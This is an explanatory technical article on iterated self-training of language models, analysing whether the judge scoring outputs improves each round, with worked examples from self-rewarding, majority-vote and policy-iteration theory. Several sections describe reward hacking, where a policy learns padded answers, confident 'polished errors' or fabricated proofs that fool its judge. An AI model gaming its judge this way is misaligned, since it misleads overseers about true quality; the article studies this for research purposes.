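# Iterated self-training and the assumption that the judge improves each round

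## Training loops that judge their own output, and what their guarantees assume

Iterated self-training is a family of methods in which an AI model learns from judgments made by itself, an earlier version of itself, or a system of several copies of itself. Developers then repeat the process with the updated model. Game-playing programs made the approach famous, above all AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Developers of language models adopted it because human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and because for some tasks no person can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a public transit system. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, were also concerned that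 human performance may limit how good a model can become if it learns from human preferences.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers, about three quarters of them posted in 2026, and found the same bottleneck in every branch, the reliability of whatever judges which outputs are better. Arguments that a loop will keep improving usually assume, roughly, that this judge gets better each round. This assumption contains four claims, and a loop can satisfy one of them while violating another.

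### One round of the loop

The policy is the model in training, in its role of producing answers or moves. In each round, the policy produces outputs, usually several for each prompt, and a judge scores them. The judge can be a model, a vote, a reward model (a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer), or a person with AI help. A training algorithm then uses the scores to update the policy, making outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. True quality is how well an output does what the designer wants, whether or not anything in the loop can measure it.

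At the end of the round, the developers can keep, replace or retrain the judge. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other embodied systems, describes a careful way to retrain it. The developers freeze a snapshot of the judge, rescore all the stored data with it, update the policy, and only later retrain the judge on the policy's newer attempts, so every score used in a given update comes from the same version of the judge.

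Most training algorithms also restrain the policy, and the usual measure of restraint is KL divergence. It expresses how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, often the policy as it stood before training. To estimate it, one samples outputs from the policy and averages log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to output y and π_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model. The value is zero when the two models agree on everything. For a sense of scale, take the simple procedure of drawing n answers and keeping the one that the judge scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, put its divergence at log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 0.6 for four answers and 5.9 for a thousand. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then looks for the policy that maximizes

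average judge score − β × KL divergence,

where a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without first training a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from the known solution of the penalized problem, in which the best policy gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(score/β). Rearranging this shows that an output's score equals β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the policy can train directly on pairs of better and worse answers by widening the difference in β × log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) between them. A human or automated judge must still decide which answer in each pair is better.

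Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising true quality, for instance by padding answers when the judge favours length. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, use a narrower definition in which true quality must fall as the score rises. They attribute it to the information lost when a judge reduces many features of an answer to one number. A valid proof and a fabricated one can then receive the same score, and training drifts towards whichever is easier to produce.

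### Where five schemes get their judge

In self-play, the policy competes against itself or an earlier version of itself. The rules of a board game determine who won. Language models usually have no such rules, so their training needs another way to pick a winner. SPIN counts a human-written answer as the winner over the previous round's answer. In other systems, one copy of the model sets problems for another copy, and the system checks the solutions by running a program.

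In iterated amplification, a person works with several copies of the current policy. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, the copies answer those, and the person assembles a final answer. The policy then learns to produce that answer in one step. The person and the copies together supply answers to imitate, not scores, but Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to derive a reward from this team and train the policy to maximize it.

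In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model compares outputs instead of human annotators. In Constitutional AI, an early example, those comparisons train a separate reward model, which stays frozen while it judges the policy's outputs during training. Wang and colleagues point out that this judge inherits the blind spots of the model that made the comparisons.

In the self-rewarding method of Yuan and colleagues, a model judges its own answers. It writes four candidate answers to a prompt, scores each out of five against written criteria, and trains by DPO on the highest- and lowest-scored answers. The updated model serves as both policy and judge in the next round. The team hoped that the model's judging would improve along with its answering, and tested this on a fixed set of human rankings.

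Majority-vote rewards need no grading because the judge is a tally of the policy's own answers. The policy answers the same question many times, the most frequent final answer counts as correct, and the outputs that agree with it earn the reward.

### Four claims inside "the judge gets better"

Two measurements of a judge are easy to confuse. Fixed-set accuracy is how often the judge is right on a test set that stays the same in every round. Current-output accuracy is how often it is right on what the present policy produces. With these in hand, the loose premise comes apart as follows:

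- The judge's fixed-set accuracy rises from round to round.
- Its current-output accuracy does not fall.
- It stays ahead of the policy, in the sense that selecting among the policy's outputs still makes them better.
- It stays accurate when training optimizes the policy against it.

Fixed-set accuracy is the easiest of these to measure, because the developers collect the correct verdicts only once. It can rise while current-output accuracy falls, even if the judge doesn't get worse at anything. Suppose, for example, that the outputs are either ordinary answers, which may be right or wrong, or polished errors, which are wrong answers with a confident, well-formatted derivation. The judge handles ordinary answers well and polished errors badly, and it improves on both between round 1 and round 2.

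| Invented example | Judge right, round 1 | Judge right, round 2 | Share of fixed test set | Share of policy's outputs, round 1 | Share of policy's outputs, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 85% | 89% | 86% | 90% | 52% |
| Polished errors | 35% | 39% | 14% | 10% | 48% |

The judge's accuracy rises from 78% to 82% on the fixed set but falls from 80% to 65% on the policy's current outputs. The whole drop comes from the policy, which now produces polished errors almost half the time because the judge accepted most of them in round 1 and training made them more common. A developer who looked only at the fixed set would conclude that the judge had improved. They would need a hidden check, meaning a test of true quality that developers never show to the judge or use in training, to discover that at least 48% of the outputs are now wrong.

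Judge drift is a different fault, in which the judge's standards change from round to round without tracking true quality. For example, a model that judges itself may come to prefer its own phrasing. In the invented example, the standards instead moved slightly in the right direction, and the outputs moved much further.

The judge's accuracy on current outputs can fall even without reward hacking. Every update changes the outputs that the judge must score, which is why *EvoRS* (2026) revises the judge during training. Real improvement in the policy also makes judging harder. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) explains that as the policy improves, its answers to a given prompt become closer in quality, and a judge that learned from earlier, cruder answers gives weak or misleading comparisons of the subtle differences that remain. The paper also shows that when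 an update moves a little probability from one answer to another, the gain in average score per unit of probability moved is exactly the difference between the judge's scores for the two, so near-identical scores leave the policy almost nothing to learn from.

Whether the judge stays ahead of the policy is a separate question. The generation-verification gap measures this as the improvement in the policy's outputs when the judge selects among them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap as the average true quality of the outputs after reweighting by the judge's scores, minus their average true quality before. For a judge that only accepts or rejects, the gap is positive exactly when the judge is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

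The gap and the judge's accuracy are only loosely connected, as two made-up examples show. Suppose half of the policy's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones (its false-positive rate). This judge is right only 65% of the time, but about 62% of the answers it accepts are correct. Selection therefore adds roughly 12 percentage points, which gives the loop better answers to train on. If instead the policy is correct 95% of the time and the judge accepts everything, the judge is right 95% of the time, but its gap is zero because it filters nothing out.

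Song and colleagues' measurements suggest that whether checking is easier than producing depends on the model and the task. People often justify self-training by assuming that it is easier. For a fixed policy, a stronger judge increased the accuracy gained by selecting among the policy's answers. A stronger policy reduced that gain when the judge stayed the same, because its errors were harder to detect. On trivia questions, the gain stayed below one percentage point for models of every size tested, presumably because a model that does not know a fact cannot check it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking is easier, a 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing from judging its own solutions. A 72-billion-parameter model from the same family solved 9% of the puzzles unaided and gained 17 percentage points from selection.

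If the policy keeps improving, it will eventually catch up with a frozen judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trains a problem-setter, a solver and a judge together, and includes a comparison run with the judge frozen. That run kept pace with the full system for a while, then fell behind. According to the paper, this happened when the solver reached the frozen judge's ceiling and the scores stopped separating good answers from bad.

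The remaining claim, accuracy under optimization, is the most demanding. Current-output accuracy concerns one policy at a time, but this claim covers every policy that training might find, including those that would score well for bad reasons. Gao and colleagues trained policies against a frozen judge and found that a stand-in for true quality rose at first, then declined as the KL divergence grew. Later work found the same rise and fall in DPO, which uses no separate reward model. With no limit on the policies it covers, the claim is close to unattainable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a theorem by Skalse and colleagues that, outside trivial cases, a judge no policy can hack must rank all policies in the same order as true quality does.

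So the useful version comes with a budget: the judge stays accurate as long as the policy stays within some KL divergence K of the reference model. Aouad and colleagues worked out what the judge's training data can support. In their model, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons behind the judge, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Whichever of the two terms is smaller sets the limit. Moving the policy further does not help once the comparisons are the bottleneck, and more comparisons help slowly: going from a thousand to a million (with p equal to 1) raises that ceiling by a factor of about 1.4. In experiments where a large reward model stood in for human taste, a curve of this shape fitted the results closely. The theorem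 assumes, however, that the developers choose the comparison pairs without any information about which answers are good. A judge that they retrain each round on the outputs of an already improved policy breaks that assumption, so the bound does not settle what an iterated loop can gain.

### Which scheme needs which claim

Each claim matters more in some schemes than in others. The table sorts the schemes by what one would have to show to argue that they keep improving. Self-play has two rows because its judge differs so much between games and language models. The table also includes a proof checker, a program that verifies formal proofs line by line, for comparison.

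| Scheme | Source of the judge | Fixed-set accuracy must rise? | Current-output accuracy must hold? | Must stay ahead of the policy? | Must withstand optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play in a board game | Rules of the game | No | Holds by definition | No | Holds by definition |
| Self-play against human-written answers | Human text always wins | No | Yes: the human text must really be better | Yes, and it stops at human level | Little: the policy only imitates a fixed set of texts |
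| Iterated amplification | A person with copies of the policy | Yes, to go beyond what the person can judge alone | Yes | Yes, in every round | Yes if the policy maximizes a score, less if it imitates |
| RLAIF with a frozen judge | A separate AI model | No | Yes, down to a usable level | Until training stops | Yes, within the KL budget |
| Self-rewarding | The policy itself | Yes, if gains are to continue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
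| Majority vote | A tally of the policy's answers | No | Yes | Yes: the vote must beat a single answer | Yes: the policy can raise its score by agreeing with itself |
| Proof checker | A fixed program | No | Holds by construction | No | Holds by construction |

Some schemes need none of the claims in full. A frozen judge only has to be good enough for how much the policy will change during training, rather than improve each round, and the developers can stop before it fails. This weaker assumption supports only a weaker guarantee, since a loop with a frozen judge must eventually end.

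Board games and proof checkers avoid the problem in another way, because their verdicts do not depend on the policy. Chen and colleagues reserve "verifier" for mechanisms that guarantee soundness and use "judge" for learned or prompted ones that do not. They rank proof checkers first among training signals, above software tests, which can pass a faulty program, and well above a model's confidence in its own answers. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but does not check whether that statement is what the designer meant. Training can also fail even when the verdicts are sound. The survey cites training runs on code in which a checkable pass-or-fail reward raised performance and then, in the same run, lowered it, sometimes almost to zero.

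For majority vote, the question in the table is whether the vote is more accurate than a single answer, which is again a generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) measured this gap as the accuracy of the vote minus the accuracy of one sampled answer, and found it positive on three of its test sets. This shows that the vote is more accurate at the start, but not whether it remains so under training that rewards agreement.

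### Three kinds of guarantee

Writers on self-training speak of guarantees in at least three senses, and the four claims bear on them unequally.

A convergence guarantee shows that after enough rounds the policy approaches some fixed point, or some error shrinks to zero. It need not involve true quality. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, prove results of this kind for a loop whose reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer. Their theorem on a single update defines failure as the updated model putting at most half of its probability on its favourite answer. A model that puts 99% of its probability on a wrong answer therefore counts as a success. These results assume none of the four claims, because the loop only has to be right about the model's own preferences.

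A guarantee of improvement every round is stronger, and it does concern true quality. Song and colleagues give the basic inequality, in which the gain in one round is at least the generation-verification gap minus the update error, the amount by which the trained policy falls short of the selected outputs it learned from. When they repeated the process on grade-school mathematics, with models of four sizes judging their own answers, the gap shrank to nearly zero within two or three rounds. The inequality still held, but it no longer guaranteed any improvement. They suggest that the models had by then converged on wrong answers to some questions, which would make these runs a case of convergence without further improvement.

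A different kind of guarantee is that training preserves a property, which is argued by induction. If the starting system is honest, and each round of judging and updating preserves honesty, then the system is honest after any number of rounds. Iterated amplification depends on this kind of reasoning because it has no external objective. Christiano and colleagues are explicit that what counts as a good answer is defined only by how the person combines the answers to subquestions, so the policy has to learn the goal along with the skill. If a round fails to preserve the property, the flawed system it produces is used to train the next one.

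A rise in average quality does not show that properties such as honesty have been preserved. A policy could go from 60% to 70% correct answers and, over the same rounds, stop expressing uncertainty. A judge that scores only correctness would record steady progress. To protect honesty, the judge has to be accurate on the dishonest outputs, which may be rare. If they make up 1% of the policy's outputs, a judge can miss every one and still be 99% accurate on current outputs.

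## Convergence proofs for self-rewarding, and what they prove

Fu and colleagues try to explain why a model that judges its own answers should keep improving over several rounds instead of degenerating. They use the log-probability the model assigns to an answer as the reward, in place of Yuan and colleagues' written criteria. This makes the loop easier to analyse, and they cite experiments in which such rewards beat trained reward models on reasoning tasks. But it also removes a possible source of correction. A model that grades an answer may find a mistake in text it was likely to write, whereas the log-probability of that text is high whether or not it contains a mistake.

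### The condition number

In each round the current policy π_t writes two answers, y and y′, to each of n prompts. The difference in reward between them is log π_t(y) − log π_t(y′). Training then fits a new policy π so that β × log(π(y)/π_t(y)) differs between the two answers by the same amount. This expression is the DPO score from the previous section, with π_t as the reference model. The current policy is therefore both judge and reference model, and the new policy takes over both roles in the next round.

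The central quantity in the proofs is the policy condition number,

κ_t = average over prompts x of 1/π_t(y*_t | x),

where y*_t is the policy's favourite answer to x, the one to which it gives the highest probability. If the policy puts all its probability on one answer to each prompt, κ is 1. If each favourite has probability one half, κ is 2, and a policy that spreads its probability evenly over M answers has a κ of M. For language models the number can be enormous, because an answer is a whole sequence of tokens. Suppose an answer runs to 100 tokens and the likeliest next token never has a probability above 90%. The favourite then has a probability of at most 0.9^100, and κ is at least 38,000 or so.

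A large κ makes a single round unreliable. Fu and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 states that there are hard cases in which any algorithm, after one round on n samples, leaves a share of prompts of at least roughly

√(κ_0 × log|Π| / n)

on which the policy gives its favourite a probability of one half or less. Here κ_0 is the condition number of the starting model, |Π| is the number of candidate policies that training can choose from, and "roughly" hides constants and logarithmic factors. They chose one half as the threshold because greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at each step, can miss a favourite whose probability is no higher than that.

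### The bound after T rounds

Theorem 5.3 gives an upper limit on the same kind of failure after T rounds. With high probability, the share of prompts on which the final policy gives its own favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

(1/(γδ√n)) × [1/√c + √κ_0 / (1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)].

- δ is the permitted shortfall from certainty. With δ = 0.1, a prompt counts as a failure if the favourite has 90% or less.
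- n is the number of prompts in each round.
- c is the minimum confidence, the lowest probability that any policy in the run gives to its favourite on any prompt.
- γ is the margin, the smallest difference in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, again over every prompt and every policy in the run.

The theorem also assumes that β is at most about 1/√n and that the set of candidate policies contains the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem.

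Only the term with κ_0 depends on the starting model, and it shrinks exponentially as T grows. Fu and colleagues conclude that iteration overcomes a poor starting model. The early rounds make the model consistent with itself, and after that the error falls in proportion to 1/√n, as in ordinary statistical learning.

The proof works by tracking κ from round to round. It first shows that the failure share in one round is at most about (√κ/√n + β log κ)/(γδ), with κ taken from the round before. An average of 1/π can be computed by adding up how often 1/π exceeds each possible level, and each of those frequencies is a failure share of this kind. The limit on failures therefore becomes a limit on the next κ:

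κ_t ≤ M + K√κ_{t−1},

where M = 1 + 1/c and K shrinks as n grows. The square root pulls large values down quickly. With M = 6 and K = 1, for instance, a κ of 10,000 falls to at most 106, then 16, 10 and 9.2, and settles at 9. Mathematicians call such a map a contraction, because each application brings any two starting values closer together. Near the resting point the remaining distance shrinks each round by a factor of about 1/(1 + √(nc)), which is where the exponential term in the theorem comes from.

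### Assumptions about rounds that have not happened yet

Both c and γ are minimums over all rounds from 0 to T, so a developer cannot measure either before training. A positive c already means that no policy in the run becomes very diffuse on any prompt. The theorem therefore assumes good behaviour in future rounds rather than deriving it. Fu and colleagues defend both constants as standard in the field and point out that exact ties between two answers almost never occur in models with continuous parameters. But near-ties do occur, and because γ is in the denominator, one near-tie on one prompt in one round can push the bound above 1, where it rules nothing out.

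A more serious difficulty is that the definition of c includes round 0. If the starting model gives its most likely response to every prompt a probability of at least c, then κ_0 is at most 1/c. In the numerical illustration above, M = 6 means c = 1/5, so κ_0 could not have exceeded 5 and the fall from 10,000 could not have happened. In general, √κ_0 is at most 1/√c, so the bracket in the theorem lies between 1/√c and 2/√c whatever T is, and further rounds can at best halve the bound. The paper's formula for the number of rounds needed for the starting model's influence to fade, log(cκ_0)/log(1 + √(nc)), is always zero or negative. Defining c from round 1 onwards could repair this, but the theorem would then assume that recovery from a poor starting model was complete after one round.

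The bound also requires many prompts in practice. For the 100-token answers from before, c is about 1/38,000. If γ is 0.4 and δ is 0.5, and we ignore the hidden factors, the bound doesn't drop below 1 until n reaches about a million prompts per round.

Like the single-update theorem, the bound after T rounds does not depend on correctness. A policy that answers "7" to every question with certainty has a perfect κ of 1. The paper presents its control of κ as a safeguard against model collapse, which it describes at one point as a model becoming narrow and overconfident. Yet κ falls as a model narrows, so an upper limit on κ rules out only the opposite fault. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference" and that extending the guarantees to full Transformers, the architecture of current language models, remains an open problem. They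 work out the case of a much simpler model with fixed features.

### Squaring the odds

An idealized version of the update shows why the method can help and where it stops helping. With unlimited data, the new policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_t(y)^(1 + 1/β). If β is 1, each round squares the odds between any two answers. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a wrong one at 0.60 and a right one at 0.40. The odds favour the wrong answer by 1.5 to 1 at first and by 2.25 to 1 after one round. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. The effect is much stronger in the theorem's own setting, where 10,000 prompts require a β of around 0.01, and in the ideal case a single round raises the odds to the power of 101.

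Suppose that, across a set of such prompts, the favourite answer has probability 0.60 each time and is right on 70% of the prompts and wrong on the other 30%.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the favourite | Probability of the other answer | κ | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.67 | 54.0% |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.44 | 57.7% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.20 | 63.4% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 68.5% |

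Mean accuracy climbs towards 70% without any outside labels, which benefits anyone who samples one answer per question. This fits the pattern that Fu and colleagues point to in published experiments, with large improvements in the early rounds and then a plateau. But the judge never gets better. Squaring the odds cannot change which of two answers is more probable, so the judge is right on the same 70% of prompts before and after training. Training instead shrinks the generation-verification gap. At the start, always choosing the more probable answer would have added 16 percentage points to the accuracy of a single sample. After three rounds, it adds 1.5.

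The remaining 30% of prompts become fixed errors. After five rounds, the right answer to one of those prompts turns up about once in 430,000 samples, so even a perfect judge introduced then would have almost no correct answers to select. If the right answer were the most likely one on only 30% of prompts, mean accuracy would fall from 46% towards 30%, but the κ column would stay the same.

Whether the loop helps therefore depends on how often the answer the starting model favours is correct. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives two conditions for rewarding a model's certainty: the starting model must already assign useful probability to good solutions, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the relevant tasks. It adds that optimization can weaken this correlation, so a correlation measured before training may not hold for long.

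*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell with every reward it tested that was based on the model's own outputs, including majority voting. Within a single problem, training amplified the model's existing preference, much as in the example. But reinforcing an error on one problem could still correct the answer to another. The example omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. The effect might move a loop above the 70% ceiling or below it, and Theorem 5.3 has no term that would distinguish the two cases.

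### Sharpening

Fu and colleagues built on *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024), which analysed a single round with the same reward. Training a model on its own outputs cannot give it new information, so Huang, Block and colleagues propose that the gain is computational. Calculating the probability of a given answer takes little compute, but finding the most probable complete answer is intractable in the worst case. A model may therefore rarely produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Training makes that answer easy to produce, an effect they call sharpening.

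Huang and colleagues define success more strictly than Fu and colleagues do. On all but a small share ε of prompts, a sharpened model must put at least 1 − δ of its probability on the *starting* model's top answer. Fu and colleagues instead compare the final policy with its own latest top answer. An algorithm that ignored its data and answered "7" to everything would fail Huang and colleagues' test but pass Fu and colleagues' later one. It is also a counterexample to Theorem 4.1 as worded, because the theorem is supposed to hold for any algorithm and this one never fails by the theorem's definition. The bound makes sense if one measures failure against the starting model's top answer, and it is then essentially Huang and colleagues' lower bound, rearranged to give the failure rate.

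The simplest method in the analysis draws N answers to each prompt and trains the model on the most probable one. This works only if the samples include the model's most probable answer overall, so N must be at least on the order of κ_0/ε. With a κ_0 of 38,000 and an ε of 0.1, that means 380,000 samples per prompt. The requirement is much weaker if answers that are nearly as probable also count. For some classes of model, a reinforcement learning method that explores unusual answers avoids the dependence on κ_0.

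Huang and colleagues distinguish sharpening from task performance. They write that it is "unclear a-priori" whether any self-reward tracks success on a task, and they test this experimentally. They ran seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 answers to each prompt and keeping the most probable. This beat a single random sample for every model and task. Results were mixed against greedy decoding, which is the more relevant comparison because it takes no more compute than one sample. Every model improved on at least one task, and each task had at least one model that improved. In some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One cause was a weak starting model whose probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct. Another was a preference for short answers, which tend to have higher probability because they contain fewer tokens. On grade-school mathematics, this preference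 favoured GPT-3.5 answers that skipped the reasoning.

They then trained on the selected answers in four combinations that had looked promising. Each run's best checkpoint was 2% to 19% more accurate, in relative terms, than the original model with greedy decoding. This shows that the gain can be trained into a model, but the figures are optimistic because they come from combinations and checkpoints selected for good results.

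### Measuring capability by uncertainty

A different approach is to describe the training curve directly. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, track two quantities. Solver uncertainty, U_s, is the average negative log-probability of an answer that the model samples. Verifier uncertainty, U_v, is the same average for answers that the model selects from 16 candidates, by discarding those it grades poorly and keeping the most probable of the rest, adjusted for length. Lower uncertainty counts as higher capability. Their equations are

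dU_s/dt = −αE and dU_v/dt = −βE,

where E is a driving force that grows with the gap U_s − U_v, α and β are constants with α larger than β, and this β has nothing to do with the KL penalty. If E depends linearly on the gap, both uncertainties fall exponentially towards a limit, and a larger gap at the start leads to a lower final solver uncertainty.

These equations are assumptions borrowed from potential energy in physics, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not derive them from how neural networks learn. One of the assumptions is that the judge improves during training, since a positive β means that verifier uncertainty falls while the driving force is positive. The curves do fit well, explaining over 90% of the variation in uncertainty for Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Accuracy also rose from 30% to 45% on the training problems from MATH, a set of competition questions.

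The weak point is using uncertainty to measure capability. Across most combinations of model and mathematics task, the correlation between uncertainty and accuracy was −0.9 or stronger, so accuracy rose as uncertainty fell. For Phi-3.5-mini on MATH, however, the correlation was about +0.17. After several passes through the data, uncertainty and accuracy fell together, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the model learning from its confident wrong answers. They still report a strong exponential fit for all the models, including this one. The exponential law therefore fits about equally well whether a model is improving or getting worse as it becomes more certain. In another run, Llama-3.2-3B on grade-school mathematics, the answers that the model selected became less accurate than its unselected ones after eight passes. The judge was then less accurate than the policy, which the equations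 do not allow for.

Sun and colleagues also replaced some of the model's selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Where this made the selected answers more accurate at the start, final accuracy was 0.1 to 3.4 percentage points higher than with self-training alone. In the one case where it made them less accurate, final accuracy was 0.8 points lower. Four cases are only modest evidence, but the test measured accuracy, and the results suggest that the quality of the selected answers matters more than whether a gap in uncertainty exists.

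### Saturation with a judge that makes no mistakes

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, study a loop in which an external check decides whether each answer is correct. The policy answers n questions, the developers keep only the correct answers, and the policy trains on those. True quality enters the theorem directly, because what it bounds is accuracy. If V is the accuracy before a round, then with high probability the accuracy afterwards is at least

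1 − h − A/√(n(V − B/√n)),

where h is the share of questions that are unusually hard for the model, and A and B are constants that depend on the number of candidate policies and the required level of certainty. Liu and colleagues describe this as a feedback loop: a more accurate policy has more of its answers accepted, so it gets more training data in the next round.

As a hypothetical example, suppose h is 0.05, A/√n is 0.1 and B is negligible. A policy that starts at 20% accuracy is then guaranteed at least 73% after one round, 83% after two and 84% after three, where the guarantee stops rising. If the starting accuracy is below about 1%, too few answers pass the check and the guarantee fails. If it is above 84%, the guarantee is lower than the accuracy the policy already has. This ceiling comes from the limited number of questions and the hard cases, not from the judge. With unlimited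 data, the same theory would predict perfect accuracy after one round, which Liu and colleagues reject as unrealistic.

Their experiments show the same thing. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-8B went from 27.5% to 30.7% in three rounds with 2,400 questions per round. With 600, it dropped to 21.6% after one round and recovered only to 23.5% after three. With the larger set, drawing 16 answers to each question instead of one raised the final figure to 32.9%. Tasks of medium difficulty gave the largest gains. On easy problems from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection of generated exercises, Llama-3.2-3B rose from 37% to 54%, while Qwen3-32B, which started at 98%, lost about a point. So a plateau, or even a decline, is not by itself evidence that the judge has failed, and finding out whether it has requires looking at its verdicts.

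Since accuracy at the start matters so much, the order of the questions may matter too. Liu and colleagues compare training on a fixed mixture of difficulties with a curriculum that moves from easy questions to hard ones over the rounds. They prove that the curriculum has a higher guaranteed minimum accuracy when the steps in difficulty are moderate and there are enough questions, but this does not settle which method ends up more accurate. In a synthetic task about shortest paths through a network, the curriculum usually began to outperform the fixed mixture at between 2,000 and 3,000 questions per round. On DeepMind Mathematics the effect varied widely. A mostly staged curriculum finished 17 percentage points ahead of the fixed mixture on one type of arithmetic problem, while a fully staged one finished almost 7 points behind on finding the nearest integer root.

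## How a guarantee fails across rounds

The external check in Liu and colleagues' theory never makes a mistake, but most judges do. A mistake in one round may fade, persist or grow in later rounds. Reinforcement learning theory has exact results on how such mistakes carry over in policy iteration, a loop that alternates between judging a policy and improving it.

### Policy iteration with an imperfect judge

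A policy chooses an action in every state of an environment, such as every position in a game. The value of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from there on, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Each round begins with an estimate of every state's value under the current policy, and this estimate is the judge. The method then picks the action in each state that looks best if the current policy chooses every action after it.

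With exact values, no round can make the policy worse. Sutton and Barto prove this policy improvement theorem in their textbook chapter *Dynamic Programming*. Its premise is that, from any state, following the new policy for one step and then the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout. A second step of the new policy then does no harm either, because the premise also covers the state reached by the first step. Repeating the argument replaces the old policy entirely. Each round strictly improves the policy until it is optimal, and a finite problem has only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, so the loop eventually reaches an optimal policy. As long as the method recomputes the values for each new policy, the judge is exact in every round and so does not improve.

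Now let the estimates be wrong by up to ε in any state. One round can then lower the value of a state by as much as 2γε/(1−γ), or 18ε when γ is 0.9. If such losses simply added up, they would have no limit. But each round also shrinks the shortfall it inherits by a factor of γ, and the two effects balance at the classical bound, which Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give as

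long-run shortfall from the best possible value ≤ 2γε/(1−γ)².

This comes to 180ε at γ = 0.9 and 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. The policy can keep changing indefinitely within that distance of the optimum.

No proof can lower the bound without changing the algorithm, because there is an example that reaches it. The states form a chain, and the best action is always to move down the chain, which costs nothing. With γ at 0.9, staying put far along the chain costs almost 18ε a step. In each round the estimates are wrong in only two neighbouring states, by ε in opposite directions, and the pair shifts one state along each round. These errors are just enough to make staying look as good as moving in one state. A policy that stays there forever loses close to 180ε in total, even though the loop started from the correct values. Scherrer and Lesner give this example for value iteration, a close relative with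 the same bound, and the same chain had already been used to show that the bound can't be lowered for policy iteration. Losses on real problems are usually smaller. Bertsekas's survey *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that the bounds are often conservative and that a few rounds bring most of the eventual gain.

The timing of errors also matters. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011) describes the accumulated error as a decaying average, in which a mistake made j rounds ago has weight γ^j. *Performance Bounds for Lambda Policy Iteration* (2007) shows that only late errors count in the long run. If the judge's error stays constant, the policy therefore stays within a fixed distance of the optimum. To close that distance, either the error has to shrink towards zero or the algorithm has to change. Scherrer and Lesner changed the algorithm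 to keep the old policies and cycle through them, newest first, taking one step with each. This cuts the bound from 180ε to 18ε with the same judge.

The premise is still strong, because ε is a maximum over all states, including those that the current policy never visits but a later one might. For a language model, this resembles requiring the judge to stay accurate when training optimizes against it.

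### Conservative policy iteration

The classical bound allows individual rounds to do damage. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, wanted improvement in every round, and obtained it by taking smaller steps. Their method mixes the proposed policy π′ into the current policy π:

π_new = (1 − α)π + απ′.

At each step the agent follows π′ with a small probability α and π otherwise. The proposal's merit is its policy advantage A, the average gain from taking one action from π′ and then returning to π, measured over the states that π itself visits. The proposal may be worse than π in some states, as long as A is positive. The guaranteed improvement is

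α/(1−γ) × [A − 2αγm/(1 − γ(1−α))],

where m is the size of the largest average gain or loss from π′ in any one state. The subtracted term is there because the mixed policy visits somewhat different states from those in which A was measured. It shrinks along with α, so a small enough step always leaves a net gain.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, setting α to (1−γ)A/(4R) guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R). For rewards between 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and A = 0.1, the new policy chooses the action once in 400 steps on average, and average reward rises by at least 0.00125.

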